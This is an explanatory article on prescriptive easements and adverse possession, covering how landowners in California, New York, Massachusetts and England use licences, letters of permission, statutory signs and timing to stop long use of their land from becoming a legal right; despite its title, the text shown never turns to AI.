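# How landowners stop long use of their land from becoming a legal right, and what similar rules would ask of people dealing with AI

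## What long use can create and how to tell how much time has run

In many legal systems, a person who uses someone else's land openly, without permission and unopposed for long enough gains a legal right to keep using it. Lawyers call this prescription. For example, a neighbour who has driven across the corner of a yard for decades may be able to stop the yard's owner from building there. Owners can prevent such rights with permissions, signs, recorded notices, deposits with public authorities, closures, protest letters and lawsuits, but only if they act before the number of years set by law has passed.

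In these disputes, the owner is the person whose land someone else is using, and the claimant is the user who says that a right has arisen.

### What an owner can lose

Disputes between neighbours usually concern an easement, a right to use another's land for a limited purpose, such as crossing it or parking on it. The owner keeps the land and may go on using it, but may not obstruct the claimant.

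In England the public as a whole can also gain a right of way. Under section 31 of the Highways Act 1980, after 20 years of public use the courts presume that the owner gave the path to the public, a gift known as dedication, without any proof that the owner did so. The path then becomes a "highway", a term that includes footpaths. Use by motor vehicles has not counted towards a new highway since Parliament changed the law in 2006.

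The most a landowner can lose through long use is ownership of the land. Adverse possession means gaining ownership of land by occupying it for a period fixed by law. It can be hard to tell from an easement, which is a right to use the land. Joseph Singer of Harvard Law School points out in *Court wrestles with the question of whether use of a pavement area ...* that a person who parks every night on a strip of the neighbour's driveway may be making limited use of it or may be behaving as its owner. This distinction decides whether the neighbour must share the strip or loses it.

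The owner's tools protect against different losses. California's statutory sign prevents "an easement by prescription", but its text offers no protection against someone who fences off a strip and moves in. The maps and declarations that English owners deposit with their councils concern only public paths, and an English light obstruction notice concerns only the right to light, which is a single easement. Permission protects against the most kinds of claim, because someone who crosses or occupies land with the owner's permission is not building up a right. Closures, protests and lawsuits can defeat a claim to an easement or a public path. A letter may achieve little against an occupier, and the owner will generally have to recover possession by agreement or through a court.

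### How many years the claimant needs

The period of use needed to create an easement ranges from five to twenty years in the places most relevant here. In California, according to DPF Law's *Vineyard Property*, a guide by a California law firm, it is five consecutive years of open use that is "hostile" to the owner's rights, meaning without the owner's permission. In New York, a claimant must prove ten years of open, notorious, hostile and continuous use by clear and convincing evidence, a standard that the Appellate Division restated in *Sardino v Scholet Family Irrevocable Trust* (2025). In *Karp v. Tremblay* (1973), the Massachusetts Appeals Court ruled against a claimant who could not prove twenty uninterrupted years of use. Maine's statute also requires twenty years, and the Court of Appeal's *Winterburn & Anor v Bennett & Anor* (2016) gives the same period for England.

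| Place | Years of use needed for an easement | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| California | 5 | DPF Law |
| New York | 10 | New York Appellate Division |
| Massachusetts | 20 | Massachusetts Appeals Court |
| Maine | 20 | Maine's statute |
| England | 20 | Court of Appeal |

Adverse possession has its own periods and conditions, so an owner who faces an occupier should not read them off this table.

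Lord Hoffmann traced the history of the English figure in the House of Lords' *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (1999). Roman law treated long possession as a way of acquiring property. The period was originally one year for movable things and two for land. The acquirer had to have taken possession in good faith, and what the previous owner did or thought was irrelevant. English judges instead asked whether the previous owner had waited too long to sue, or whether they could presume that he had once done something to give the user a lawful title. For rights of way, they presumed a grant made before 1189, the year of Richard I's accession. Because nobody could prove what had happened that long ago, they let juries infer such a grant from use within living memory. After the Limitation Act 1623 set a twenty-year limit for certain actions to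 recover land, the judges adopted the same period for easements.

An owner could still defeat the presumption by showing that the right could not have existed in 1189, for instance because it served a house built later. Judges closed this gap by presuming a more recent grant whose document had been lost, a doctrine called lost modern grant. *Dalton v Angus* (1881) established the doctrine authoritatively. Neighbouring land had supported the claimants' factory for 27 years, and everyone at the trial accepted that no grant had ever existed. According to the summary in isurv's *Dalton v Angus*, proof that nobody had made a grant could not rebut the presumption. An owner in England therefore cannot defend a claim by saying they never agreed to the use once the twenty years have run.

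### Use as of right, and why silence counts against the owner

Under English law, use counts only if it is *as of right*, which means without force, secrecy or permission. The House of Lords held in *Sunningwell* that the claimant need not believe that the right exists.

The land there was a glebe, about ten acres of former church endowment beside the village church. Local people walked dogs on it, flew kites, picked blackberries and tobogganed when it snowed. In 1994 the diocesan board that owned it obtained planning permission for two houses. In response, the parish council applied to register the land as a village green, which would have prevented the building. The statute on greens also required twenty years' use "as of right". An inspector found plenty of use but advised rejecting the application because the villagers had not believed that the right belonged to their village alone. The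 House of Lords held that this belief was irrelevant and that the owners' tolerance of the villagers did not defeat the claim.

Tolerance is the harder point. The landowner's counsel argued that no owner can monitor everyone who strays from a footpath, that a ruling for the village would push owners to fence their paths, and that English law should not force people to be "churlish" for fear that courts would use their good nature against them. The parish council's counsel replied that tolerance is acquiescence, not permission, and the village won. An owner who leaves children alone because he likes seeing them on the field is in much the same legal position as one who never checked whether anyone was there.

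Acquiescence is an owner's failure to object to a use that the owner knew of, or should have known of, and could have stopped. Fry J, one of seven judges whose opinions the House of Lords sought in *Dalton v Angus*, thought that the whole law of prescription rested on it. In a passage that the Court of Appeal set out in full in 2016, he broke down the kind of acquiescence that creates a right of way:

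- someone does an act on another person's land
- that someone has no right to do it
- the owner knows about it
- the owner has the power to stop it, personally or through the courts
- the owner refrains from stopping it for so long that a court can reasonably refuse to let him interfere.

Some rights require fewer elements. For example, a neighbour whose window receives light does nothing on the owner's land. But Fry J could not imagine acquiescence unless the owner knew of the use, had the power to stop it, and did not exercise that power.

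In *Sunningwell*, Lord Hoffmann explained why use must be "without force, without secrecy and without permission" to create a right. He said each exclusion covers a situation in which it would not be reasonable to expect the owner to resist. Nobody should gain a right by force, an owner cannot resist use he does not know about, and an owner who has consented for a limited time has no reason to resist. Together with Fry J's list, this means prescription applies against owners who could fairly have been expected to object and did not.

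The owner's possible replies follow from it.

Permission stops long use from becoming a right because the claimant no longer lacks a right to be there. This permission, called a licence, can be withdrawn and creates no lasting right, but a person who crosses under it gives the owner no reason to object. If the owner does object clearly, the owner is no longer silent, and any use that continues is contentious and does not count, because "force" in this branch of law covers more than broken locks. The owner can also interrupt the use with an overt act that disputes the right, such as locking a gate. A gap that occurs because the claimant was away or took another road is only an intermission, since it does not involve a challenge to the right.

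An owner can avoid acquiescence without blocking the way or suing, whatever the older cases implied. Fry J's wording might suggest that only a physical barrier or a lawsuit amounts to resistance, but the Court of Appeal considered and rejected that reading.

American courts reach a similar result through presumptions. In New York, if a claimant proves the other elements, courts generally presume that the use was hostile, and the owner must then show that it was permissive. Massachusetts courts likewise presume that twenty years of unexplained use was adverse. In *Ivons-Nispel, Inc. v. Lowe* (1964), the state's highest court warned that implied acquiescence "is not necessarily the same as permission". In *Fantoni v. Assad* (2015), which Singer reports on his Harvard Law School page, neighbours walked and cycled down a path to the waterfront with the owner's knowledge, and no one objected until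 a quarrel broke out. The Massachusetts Land Court granted the easement because there was no evidence of consent.

A year later the same court reached the opposite result in *DiNino v. Newman* (2016), finding no easement over a driveway although nobody had stated or granted permission. According to Harvard Law School's *Prescriptive easement denied because longstanding use of neighboring land was presumed to be permissive*, the only facts pointing to permission were a loving family relationship between the neighbours and the owner's clear knowledge of the use. Silence among friends therefore sometimes protects the owner, but it is unreliable, because the owner in *Fantoni* also knew about the use and said nothing.

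### What to find out before choosing a tool

An owner who discovers somebody crossing the land first needs to know who is using it. Use by a single neighbour suggests an easement, while use of an English path by many strangers suggests dedication, which involves a different statute and different evidence. Many properties have both kinds of use.

The owner then needs to know what the users do and where they do it. A claimant in California must show a definite line of travel, but the Supreme Court of California has endorsed the view that only substantial changes of course defeat the claim. In that case, no two truck drivers had followed exactly the same track, and the trial judge still found a definite pattern. Tyre marks that wander a little therefore give an owner no reassurance. The extent of the use also sets the extent of the right, so a photograph showing which strip the vehicles cover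 may be as useful as a record of dates.

The starting date matters most and is often the hardest to establish. The count starts when the use began, which may be long before the present owner noticed it or bought the land. In an example from DPF Law, a man had driven over a neighbouring vineyard road for more than five years before a new owner bought the land, which was already subject to his right to use the road. A change of user may not restart the count either. In *Karp v. Tremblay*, the claimant tried to add earlier users' years to his own. The law does not forbid this, but he failed for lack of proof. Even a change of route need not restart the count. An English appeal in the case-law papers of Gloucestershire County Council concerned a path that ran across the middle of some gardens for 15 years and then along a substituted line for 18. Neither period reached twenty years, but the court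 treated them as one because the use had the same purpose throughout, and it upheld the right of way.

The last question is whether the owner had rented out the land while the use went on. In California this can decide the case, and the leading authority is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Dieterich Internat. Truck Sales, Inc. v. J. S. & J. Services, Inc* (1992).

J. E. Dieterich ran a truck sales and repair business in Colton. His service bays faced the truck stop next door, and since 1967 large trucks had reached them by crossing the truck stop's land, which was the only way in. Don Brown owned that land and had leased it out for 49 years, until 2005. In August 1989 the tenant began installing posts for new underground fuel tanks. The posts blocked the bays, and Dieterich sued. The trial judge gave him an easement against both the tenant and Brown, but it extended only 40 feet into the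 truck stop's land, not the 90 he had requested.

On appeal, the court ruled against the tenant but in favor of the landlord, Brown. Owners can stop trespassers from gaining a right by suing for trespass or ejectment, but in California only the person in possession can bring those actions, and Brown was not in possession during the lease. Dieterich pointed to a statute that lets landlords sue during a lease for "injury done to the inheritance". The court limited it to physical injury to the land, such as dumped concrete, and held that time could not begin to run against the landlord until the land came back to him. The court did not cite Fry J, but the result fits well with his analysis that an owner with no power to stop a use has not acquiesced in it. Dieterich could keep his access as against the tenant, and on the court's reasoning the five-year period against Brown would start in 2005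 at the earliest.

The decision's scope is less clear than some advice suggests. Schorr Law's *How to Stop Prescriptive Easement*, another California firm's guide, tells landlords that the five-year clock does not run while the property is under lease. In *Dieterich*, however, the lease was about eleven years old when the trucks started crossing, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a neighbour is already crossing and the owner then lets the land. An owner in that position would be unwise to assume that signing a lease stops the clock. The decision also does not settle the law elsewhere. For public paths in England, section 31 expressly lets a landlord put up and maintain a notice during the tenancy, so long as it does not harm the tenant's business or occupation. An English landlord would therefore find it harder to argue that he was powerless.

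### Why England counts backwards for public paths

To work out how long a use has run, an owner counts forward from when it began for a neighbour's easement, but backward for an English public path. Under section 31(1) of the Highways Act 1980, a way that the public has used as of right and without interruption for a full twenty years becomes a highway, unless there is sufficient evidence that nobody intended to dedicate it during that time. Section 31(2) counts the twenty years back from the date when someone brings the public's right "into question", by a notice or otherwise.

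Counting back from the first challenge makes sense because a challenge is much easier to date than the start of public use. Nobody can identify the first person to use a path, and some villagers will remember walking it as children while others moved in last year. When the owner locks a gate or puts up a notice, people complain, and both sides then know which period is in dispute. If the first challenge is an application to add the path to the definitive map, the official record of public rights of way, Parliament treats the date of the application as the end of the period.

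Suppose that walkers begin to use a track in June 2022. If the owner first challenges them in June 2041, the twenty years counted back from the challenge start in June 2021, when nobody was walking there, and the statutory presumption fails. If the owner waits until June 2043, the twenty years start in June 2023, and the walkers have used the track for the whole period. The late challenge helps the walkers because it fixes the date from which they can count back. The owner then needs evidence from within those twenty years that there was no intention to dedicate the track.

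A court may also infer dedication from less than twenty years' use if the facts support it, because section 31(9) preserves the older common-law rules.

### Acting after the period has run

An owner's sign, letter or permission changes the character only of the use that comes after it. If the earlier use has already lasted for the full required period, the right is complete and the owner cannot cancel it alone.

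Permission does not undo a right to use land if the owner gives it after the required period has ended. In *Grant of permission to use driveway 31 years after initial use ...*, Singer (2019) reports *Betts v. Smith*, a Massachusetts Land Court decision about people who had crossed a neighbour's land for more than thirty years to reach a public road. The owner gave permission 31 years after the use began, about eleven years after the twenty-year period had ended, and the court upheld an easement based on long use alone. The court rejected the claimants' written easement, because the owner's son had signed it and had no rights in the land to grant, and it also rejected their claim based on necessity.

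A protest can come too late. In *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce* (2002), an English case that the Court of Appeal later called plainly correct on its facts, a cottage owner had since 1975 used a track through an estate to reach a forest. The estate's owners objected by letter in October 1998. The letter ended his use as of right, but by then that use had lasted more than twenty years.

California's statute on recorded notices expressly provides that recording a notice does not affect rights that have already vested, or become complete. The sign statute has no such sentence. It provides that no use, however long, shall "ever ripen" into an easement if the owner posts the sign. DPF Law advises that this does not cover use that had already created an easement before the sign went up. An owner might read the statute more broadly, but DPF Law's reading seems better because "ripen" describes a right that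 is still forming.

Once the right has vested, the owner can only negotiate. The same guide suggests a written agreement in which the claimant acknowledges that both past and present use was by permission. This can work only if the claimant is willing to sign away a right they may already hold. A buyer has more leverage before completing the purchase, and can ask the seller to obtain that agreement, settle the claim in court, or lower the price. The buyer can also look for title insurance against the claim, though the firm says it is hard to get.

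**Example – the same use in different places**

A neighbour starts driving across a field on 1 June 2022. She does it openly every week, and nobody gives her permission or objects.

In California, her five years end at the end of May 2027. If the owner posts valid signs in mid-May, she is a few weeks short and no easement arises, however long she continues. Signs first posted in July are too late, and she keeps her route. A buyer who acquires the field in 2026 has the same deadline. If the field had been leased from 2020 to 2030, *Dieterich* suggests that the five years would start to run against the landlord only in 2030, although she could establish a right against the tenant in 2027.

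A New York owner has until the end of May 2032, and an owner in Massachusetts, Maine or England has until the end of May 2042. By then the field may well have a new owner, and the people who remember June 2022 may be hard to find.

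## Giving permission, including permission nobody asked for

An owner can usually stop a right from arising by permitting the use before the required years have passed, because a person with permission is no longer trespassing. The permission needs no end date, as Lord Neuberger confirmed in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Barkas) v North Yorkshire County Council* (2014), so long as the owner can withdraw it.

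The idea comes from Roman law, where a *precarium* was a free grant of land or goods that the giver could take back at will. English judges still describe use that depends on an owner's permission as *precario*. In the House of Lords case *Regina v. City of Sunderland ex parte Beresford* (2003), Lord Walker pointed out the odd result that a peaceable, open trespasser can acquire a right that a visitor with the owner's permission is unlikely to get.

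### What a licence should cover

The terms of a licence matter most when somebody tries to rely on them decades later. In *London Tara Hotel Ltd v Kensington Close Hotel Ltd*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2011 and reported by Estates Gazette, two neighbouring hotels in Kensington had a carefully drafted licence, but the owner of the road still lost.

In January 1973 London Tara Hotel Ltd gave Kensington Close Limited, which owned the hotel next door, a written licence to use its private road between the hotels. Kensington Close could use the road from year to year as part of a one-way system, but not for coaches. If Tara asked, Kensington Close had to pay £1 each January to acknowledge that it was using the road only under the licence.

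The document recorded who gave the permission, who received it and what it allowed. Collecting the £1 each year would have given Tara fresh evidence of the permission at almost no cost, but Tara never asked for the money.

In 1980 the neighbouring hotel passed to another company in the same group. The licence was personal to Kensington Close Limited, so it ended with the transfer, although it had no clause to that effect and Tara's senior managers did not know that the owner had changed. Deliveries continued, as did visits by coaches, which the licence had never covered. Nobody seems to have thought about the licence until 2006. By the time Tara told its neighbour to stop trespassing in 2007, the use had gone on without permission for more than twenty years. The court upheld a right of way that included coaches and construction vehicles.

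Tara argued that it had assumed the old arrangement was still in place. The trial judge held that an owner's mistaken belief that a licence exists does not create one, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Neuberger did not find the result unjust, because an owner who grants a personal licence need only check "every eighteen years or so" that the same person still owns the neighbouring land. He would have seen the case differently if the neighbour had concealed the change of ownership.

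Checking once in eighteen years is little work, but somebody has to remember to do it. Tara's managers knew of some sort of agreement but had not realised it was personal.

A licence can also end when the owner sells the land. In *J Alston & Sons Ltd v BOCM Pauls Ltd*, reported in Estates Gazette, a company was farming land with the owner's permission, which ended automatically when another company bought the land in 1977. A buyer who wants existing permissions to continue should grant them again by writing to the users.

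Regular payment is good evidence of a licence. In *Beresford*, Lord Walker recalled a 1903 case in which a woman and the previous owners of her premises had taken carts through an inn yard for well over 40 years, paying the innkeeper 15 shillings a year. The judges treated the payments as a series of yearly licences, so she had not gained an easement. Payment does give some protection, though. The woman could have claimed damages if the innkeeper had stopped her during a year she had paid for.

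Writing to every user separately may be impractical. An account from St John's Chambers, whose barrister represented the landowner, describes the First-tier Tribunal case *Philpott v Bovisand Park Limited*. A holiday park had agreed with a residents' association that people living on a nearby estate could walk across its land. One resident claimed an easement and said he had never heard of the agreement. The judge believed him but held that an owner can give a group permission if the owner takes reasonable steps to tell its members, for example through a representative.

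Owners should be careful about relying on that ruling, because the judge did not need it to decide the case. The resident could not prove twenty years of uninterrupted use, since he had demolished his house soon after buying it and did not finish the new one until about 2008. The ruling also relied on the park's reasonable belief that it had given him permission, whereas in *London Tara* the owner's belief that there was a licence did not help. The cases differ because the park had actually communicated permission to somebody, but a letter to each known user is safer.

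**Example – the neighbour sells her house**

A neighbour in England has driven across a field since June 2022. In May 2030 the owner writes to her by name, saying she may continue to cross by car until he withdraws permission. In June 2035 she sells her house, and the buyer drives the same route without speaking to the owner.

The letter stops the neighbour's eight years of crossing from becoming a right. But the permission was personal to her, so on the reasoning in *London Tara* the buyer has been crossing without permission since June 2035, and the owner has until the end of May 2055 to write again. If the neighbour had begun sending lorries across in 2031, the letter would not have covered them, and a separate twenty-year period could have started then.

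### When the user did not ask and does not reply

The leading English case on unrequested permission is the Court of Appeal's *BP Properties Ltd v Buckler* (1987), which concerned adverse possession of a farmhouse near Penarth in South Wales.

Frederick Buckler, the tenant of Great House Farm, last paid rent in 1953, and his tenancy ended in February 1955. That July the landlord took back the farmland but left the family in the farmhouse, because Buckler's wife, Mary, had recently had a leg amputated and objected strongly to leaving. She came to believe she owned the farm through her grandfather. The landlord offered her a tenancy and then other housing, and she refused both.

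Under the Limitation Act 1939, an owner did not preserve the right to recover land merely by entering it or repeating a claim to it. For some years the landlord's advisers mistakenly thought that they could protect the title by calling at the farmhouse from time to time and asserting it. In December 1962 the landlord obtained a court order for possession, which could be enforced for the next twelve years. Nobody had enforced it by 1974, when a BP pension trust, by then the owner of the farm, got a court's permission to do so. A press campaign then portrayed Mrs Buckler as an elderly widow in a wheelchair who was losing her family's historic cottage to developers.

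BP changed its approach in letters dated 31 October 1974. The trust told her that it was selling the farm to BP Properties Ltd, and BP Properties told her that she could live in the house rent-free for the rest of her life. The letters reached her solicitor on 4 November, about five weeks before the twelve years ended. Her solicitors advised her to do nothing until then. She neither accepted nor refused the offer and lived in the house until her death in March 1983. When BP Properties sued for possession, her son argued that she had become the owner.

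Dillon LJ, with whom the other two judges agreed, thought it artificial to say that Mrs Buckler had accepted the offer, but held that she had become BP's licensee "whether she liked it or not". He reasoned that once the letters had arrived, BP could not have evicted her without first ending the licence and giving her a reasonable time to leave, so her possession was no longer adverse. BP Properties did not complete its purchase until May 1975, but this did not matter because it had already agreed to buy the farm when it wrote to her.

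The High Court took the same approach to a right of way in ICLR's *Odey and others v Barber* (2006). Estates Gazette's *Odey and another v Barber* records that the claimants owned a field where people rode motorcycles. The claimants reached the field along the defendant's track. An earlier owner of the track had given earlier owners of the field permission they had not requested. Allyson Colby, a property law consultant, reports in Estates Gazette's *PP 2007/13* (2007) that the judge had to decide whether permission counts only if somebody asks for it. He held that unrequested permission counts too.

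Colby describes *O'Mara v Gascoigne*, a 1996 decision of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, as conclusive on unrequested permission. The judge held that "acting on leave volunteered is as much an acceptance of it" as acting on leave that the user requested. This fits the basis of prescription in that state, where a claimant must prove that the owner knew of the use and did nothing to prevent or limit it, according to the land registry NSW LRS's guidance, *Easements created by prescription*.

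*O'Mara* and *Buckler* reach the same result, but in *O'Mara* the user accepts the permission by acting on it, while in *Buckler* acceptance is unnecessary. Dillon LJ's reasoning in *Buckler* seems sounder for a user who ignores a letter. If she drove along a track every day before the letter came and still does, her driving doesn't show whether she accepts the permission or threw the letter away.

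### Whether an owner should be able to do this

It may seem unfair that an owner can change another person's legal position with a letter that the person ignores. Mrs Buckler was five weeks from the end of the period when two letters defeated her claim, which years of visits had failed to do. Dillon LJ acknowledged that an owner who wants to avoid the bad publicity of an eviction could use a letter to preserve his title for many years, then evict the occupier when it suits him. That is hard to reconcile with a statute under which repeating a claim to the land was not enough to preserve title.

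One answer is that an owner gives something up by granting permission, but not by repeating a claim. Before the letters, BP could have had Mrs Buckler removed, but afterwards it had to treat her as lawfully in the house. She could also have replied, and Dillon LJ thought the result might have been different if she had plainly told BP that she rejected the letters and already owned the property.

This answer is less convincing for an ordinary right of way. BP promised a home for life, but most owners who write to a neighbour will keep the power to withdraw permission at any time, so they give up little. A user who follows Dillon LJ's suggestion and rejects the permission also risks the lawsuit she had avoided because of the letter.

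An owner who gives permission before the period is complete takes no right away from the user, because the user doesn't have one yet. The owner could sue the day before the period ends and win, and giving permission is a milder use of the same power.

### Unrequested permission in the United States

The Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes, the American Law Institute's 2000 summary of the law, supports the same conclusion as *Buckler*. Section 2.16 requires the use to be adverse to the owner. *Balancing Interests*, a 2015 comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, quotes the official commentary, which defines adverse use as use "made without the consent of the landowner" and without other authorisation. *Balancing Interests* also notes that the owner could generally sue over such use. Under this definition, an owner who gives permission by letter has consented, whether or not the user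 replies.

State courts do not have to follow the Restatement, and many describe the requirement as use that is "adverse and hostile, under a claim of right". A user who ignores an unrequested letter of permission could argue that her use still meets this description, because she still claims a right and her attitude to the owner has not changed. A court that looks mainly at what the owner allowed would probably reject that argument, but one that focuses on the user's claim might accept it. An American owner should check state law before relying on a letter alone. Having the user sign a copy largely avoids the problem.

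American courts also disagree about who must prove whether the use was permitted. Most, including New York's, presume that the use was adverse, so owners in those states need a dated copy of the letter and proof of delivery. North Carolina's courts make the claimant prove that the use was not permitted.

### How permitted use can become adverse again

A person who uses land with permission can repudiate that permission by rejecting it and claiming to use the land as of right. The period of use needed to gain a legal right starts only once the person makes this known to the owner.

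The Oregon Supreme Court's *Hamann v. Brimm* (1975) shows how hard it can be to turn permitted use into a legal right. In 1948 Fred LaForge sold some of his land to Hamann and told him he could use a gravel road on the land LaForge was keeping. LaForge later sold his remaining land to the defendants, and Hamann sold one of his lots to the Kettlers. In 1973 the defendants told the Kettlers that any further use of the road would be trespass. Hamann and the Kettlers won an easement at trial, but the Supreme Court reversed because they had not proved any substantial change in the use LaForge had originally allowed.

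The court relied on the Restatement of 1944, under which a user's rejection of permission has no effect unless the owner actually knows of it. A reasonable opportunity to find out is not enough, but it does not matter who tells the owner. Minnesota's Supreme Court had likewise required, in 1896, that the owner know of the hostile claim.

The Oregon decision leaves the checking to the people using the land, whereas *London Tara* leaves it to the owner. In Oregon the permission survived a sale on each side, and the claimants could not rely on the owners' failure to investigate. In England the hotel lost the right to keep its neighbour off the road because it had not checked who that neighbour was. The facts partly explain the difference, since LaForge had let the whole public use the road, so his permission covered whoever bought a lot from Hamann. Even so, an owner who has granted a personal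 licence has more to keep track of under the English decision.

An occupier who successfully repudiates a permission still loses the years of possession that came before it. Under the 1939 Act applied in *Buckler*, if adverse possession stopped before the owner's claim was barred, a new period could begin only when somebody took adverse possession of the land again. An occupier who repudiated a licence in the eleventh year would therefore have had to wait another twelve years, during which the owner, who now knew about the claim, could sue.

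### Why silence and kindness are not permission

Owners who never wrote anything down often say later that they were happy for people to be there. *Beresford* shows why this fails.

The land was the Sports Arena, an open area of grass in Washington, Tyne and Wear. From at least 1977, local people played games, picnicked and walked their dogs there. The development corporation that owned it put in benches to seat 1,100 people for a royal visit, and both the corporation and later owners mowed the grass. When the city council approved a college on the site, residents applied to register it as a village green. The council refused, arguing that the benches and the mowing implied permission.

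The House of Lords decided for the residents. After *Sunningwell*, the council could not rely on mere tolerance, so it relied on its own conduct. Lord Bingham found that conduct ambiguous, because a council would also mow a green that the public had a right to use. He added that encouraging people to use land strengthens their claim to a right. Lord Rodger thought a licence requires a positive act by which the owner grants something he can withdraw.

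The Supreme Court held in *Barkas* that *Beresford* was wrongly decided. Public authorities had set the Sports Arena aside for recreation, so the residents had been entitled to use it all along and were not building up a right by long use. A private landowner cannot rely on that reasoning. Lord Neuberger left the rule on tolerance in place and remarked that private owners are expected to protect their own rights.

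An owner can communicate permission without using the word. Lord Bingham's example was an owner who shuts people out on occasional days, which makes clear that he is allowing them in on the other days. Charging for entry has the same effect. Negotiations can also imply permission. In *Colin Dawson Windows Ltd v King's Lynn & West Norfolk Borough Council* (2005), the court held that a reasonable person would have understood the company to have permission to stay while it negotiated to buy the land, so its claim to adverse possession failed.

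A land user's request for permission does not by itself stop time from running toward a legal right. The Estates Gazette describes a case in which an occupier took up a right to cut hay in 1984, and the judge held that time did not run while that permission lasted. Time started at the end of August 1984, and a later oral request for a new licence did not stop it. An owner who receives such a request should answer it, because the reply creates the licence.

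### When to permit and when to prohibit

Giving permission is usually better than forbidding the use for an owner who can live with it now but wants to be able to end it later. Permission works even if the user carries on as before, whereas an owner who forbids the use may have to show that he objected clearly and kept objecting. A failed attempt to stop people can even strengthen their claim. *Balancing Interests* describes a 1974 Missouri case in which landowners put a chain and barricades across a road and the users promptly moved them. The court held that moving the barriers helped the users' case. If there are too many users to write to, an owner can give permission by sign or, in some American states, by a recorded notice.

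Prohibition makes more sense than permission when the use is doing damage or the owner plans to build soon. A licensee is entitled to reasonable time to leave, so an owner who has given permission may not be able to clear the site quickly. A permission letter also proves that the owner knew about the use, which will help the claimant if the letter came too late or the licence has since lapsed.

The greatest risk is that the user spends money relying on the permission. In *Sardino*, three families owned neighbouring camps on Big Moose Lake in New York, which at first they could reach only by boat. Around 1968 they jointly built a road across their plots, and shared its upkeep for about 50 years. In 2018 one family moved its section of the road and, according to the others, denied them access. The New York Appellate Division found no prescriptive easement, because the families' agreement implied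 permission and nobody had asserted a hostile right before 2018. The court relied on letters in which one of the owners called the road a "triple-venture".

The court still gave the neighbours an easement under estoppel, a doctrine that can hold an owner to a representation that an easement exists if someone has reasonably relied on it. The neighbours had paid to build and maintain the road, believing they were entitled to use it, and the agreement that had defeated their claim from long use helped show that their reliance was reasonable. An owner who gives permission should therefore state in writing that it creates no lasting right, and should object before the user starts paying to surface the track.

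## Posting signs that prevent a right from arising

An owner who has too many users to write to can put up a sign. In California the sign gives permission, using wording supplied by statute, while the usual English sign forbids the use. Either can prevent a right from arising, but they work in different ways, so a sign copied from one place may not work in the other.

### California's statutory sign

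Under section 1008 of the California Civil Code, use of land can never become an easement by prescription, "no matter how long continued", if the owner posts signs with the statute's wording or something very close to it. The sign should read "Right to pass by permission, and subject to control, of owner", followed by a colon and the reference "Section 1008, Civil Code". California's legislature added the section in 1965, according to a note in the code, and it was still there in 2026.

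The owner can post a sign at each entrance to the property, or post signs along the boundary no more than 200 feet apart. For example, a square 40-acre parcel has a perimeter of 5,280 feet, so the owner would need 27 signs along the boundary, but only two at the entrances if it has two entrances.

Entrance signs are cheaper, but the owner has to know where all the entrances are. Section 1008 does not define "entrance", and a gap in a hedge that a neighbour drives through every day could well count as one. If it does, an owner who misses it has not posted a sign at "each entrance". Boundary signs avoid that problem, so they are better for open land that people can enter anywhere. Fenced land with two gates needs only two entrance signs, so putting 27 along the boundary would waste money.

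Section 1008 does not require the claimant to have read the sign. The sign refers only to passing, but the section applies to any use that might otherwise become an easement, so it should also cover a neighbour who parks on the land. The section does not stop anyone from gaining ownership by adverse possession.

DPF Law explains that the sign defeats a claim because it gives everyone notice that the use is permitted, and permitted use is not adverse. A letter of permission gives the same notice to one neighbour. A "No Trespassing" sign would not have this effect, because its wording is not substantially that of the statute. It also refuses permission, and use without the owner's permission is adverse in California, so the claimant could still show adverse use.

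In *Grant v. Ratliff* (Justia), a landowner posted signs in time to prevent a right from arising. C. Wayne Ratliff put up section 1008 signs on his land after the Grants bought the parcel next door in 1997. The trial court found that continuous adverse use could not have begun before 1994, so the signs ended it after about three years, short of the five the law required.

### Who may post the sign

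A correctly worded sign has no effect if the wrong person posts it. In *Aaron v. Dunham* (2006), the Aarons owned land next to the Dunhams' in Fortuna, California. The oil company Texaco had built a road across the Dunhams' land to reach its gas wells, under a lease with landowners in the area. The Aarons and the previous owners of their property used the road because it was convenient. Texaco had posted a sign on it stating that use of the road required permission.

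According to a case summary by KMTG, a California law firm, the Dunhams revoked permission to use the road by telling the previous owners shortly before the Aarons bought in 2000. The Aarons sued as soon as they moved in, and a jury gave them an easement, which the California Court of Appeal upheld. People had used the road for more than twenty years, and without interruption from at least 1990 to 1995, which was long enough to create an easement. Texaco's sign did not help the Dunhams, because Texaco did not own the land and had no authority to give permission.

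The sign works by giving permission, and permission has to come from somebody entitled to give it. This may seem hard on the Dunhams, since a driver would have read the same words whoever put up the sign.

A tenant can still post a valid sign if the owner has authorised it. *Posting property and prescriptive easements* (Bernhardt, 2006) describes Texaco as a lessee that was not the landowner's authorised agent, which implies that an authorised agent's sign would have counted. *"Right to pass by permission" sign may protect your property* (Richman, 2006) advises owners to give a tenant that authority in writing or, preferably, to post the sign themselves. A tenant is often the first to notice strangers on the land, so it makes sense to include the authority in the lease.

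### A claim that the California sign may not stop

Neighbours who cannot gain a prescriptive easement may still be able to keep using a road under a different doctrine, as happened in *Miser v. Stureman* (California Court of Appeal, 2025).

Residents of a 17-lot subdivision had always used Sand Pit Road, a gravel road in Shasta County, to reach their homes. In 1967 the company that then owned the land under the road recorded an affidavit stating that it had posted section 1008 signs at each entrance. Marc and LouAnn Stureman bought ten acres of that land in 2017 and spent at least $250,000 turning a former school into their home. The road ran about 15 feet from their front door. In November 2019 they closed it, and their neighbours sued.

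The claim to a prescriptive easement failed before trial. The trial judge treated the affidavit as a valid notice under section 813, a separate statute on recorded notices, and the neighbours did not appeal that ruling, so neither court had to decide whether the 1967 signs satisfied section 1008.

The neighbours won on another ground, an irrevocable licence. For this, a claimant must show that the owner gave permission, expressly or by implication, and that the claimant then spent substantial money or labour in reasonable reliance on it. The trial judge inferred permission because successive owners had let people use the road for decades without objecting. One resident had built two houses, in 2005 and 2009, relying on the road for access.

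The Sturemans argued that the recorded notice should also defeat the claim to an irrevocable licence, but the California Court of Appeal disagreed. It read section 813 as dealing with prescriptive rights, and noted that section 1008, which the affidavit cited, prevents use from becoming "an easement by prescription". An owner who proves permission defeats a claim to a prescriptive easement, which requires use without permission, but not a claim to an irrevocable licence, which requires use with permission. The neighbours may eventually lose their licence, because it lasts only as long as justice requires, but until then it is equivalent to an easement.

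This is a problem for owners who use the statutory sign, because it announces the permission that a claimant to an irrevocable licence needs. The court did not decide whether the sign itself could count as that permission, because the trial judge had relied on the owners' long silence instead.

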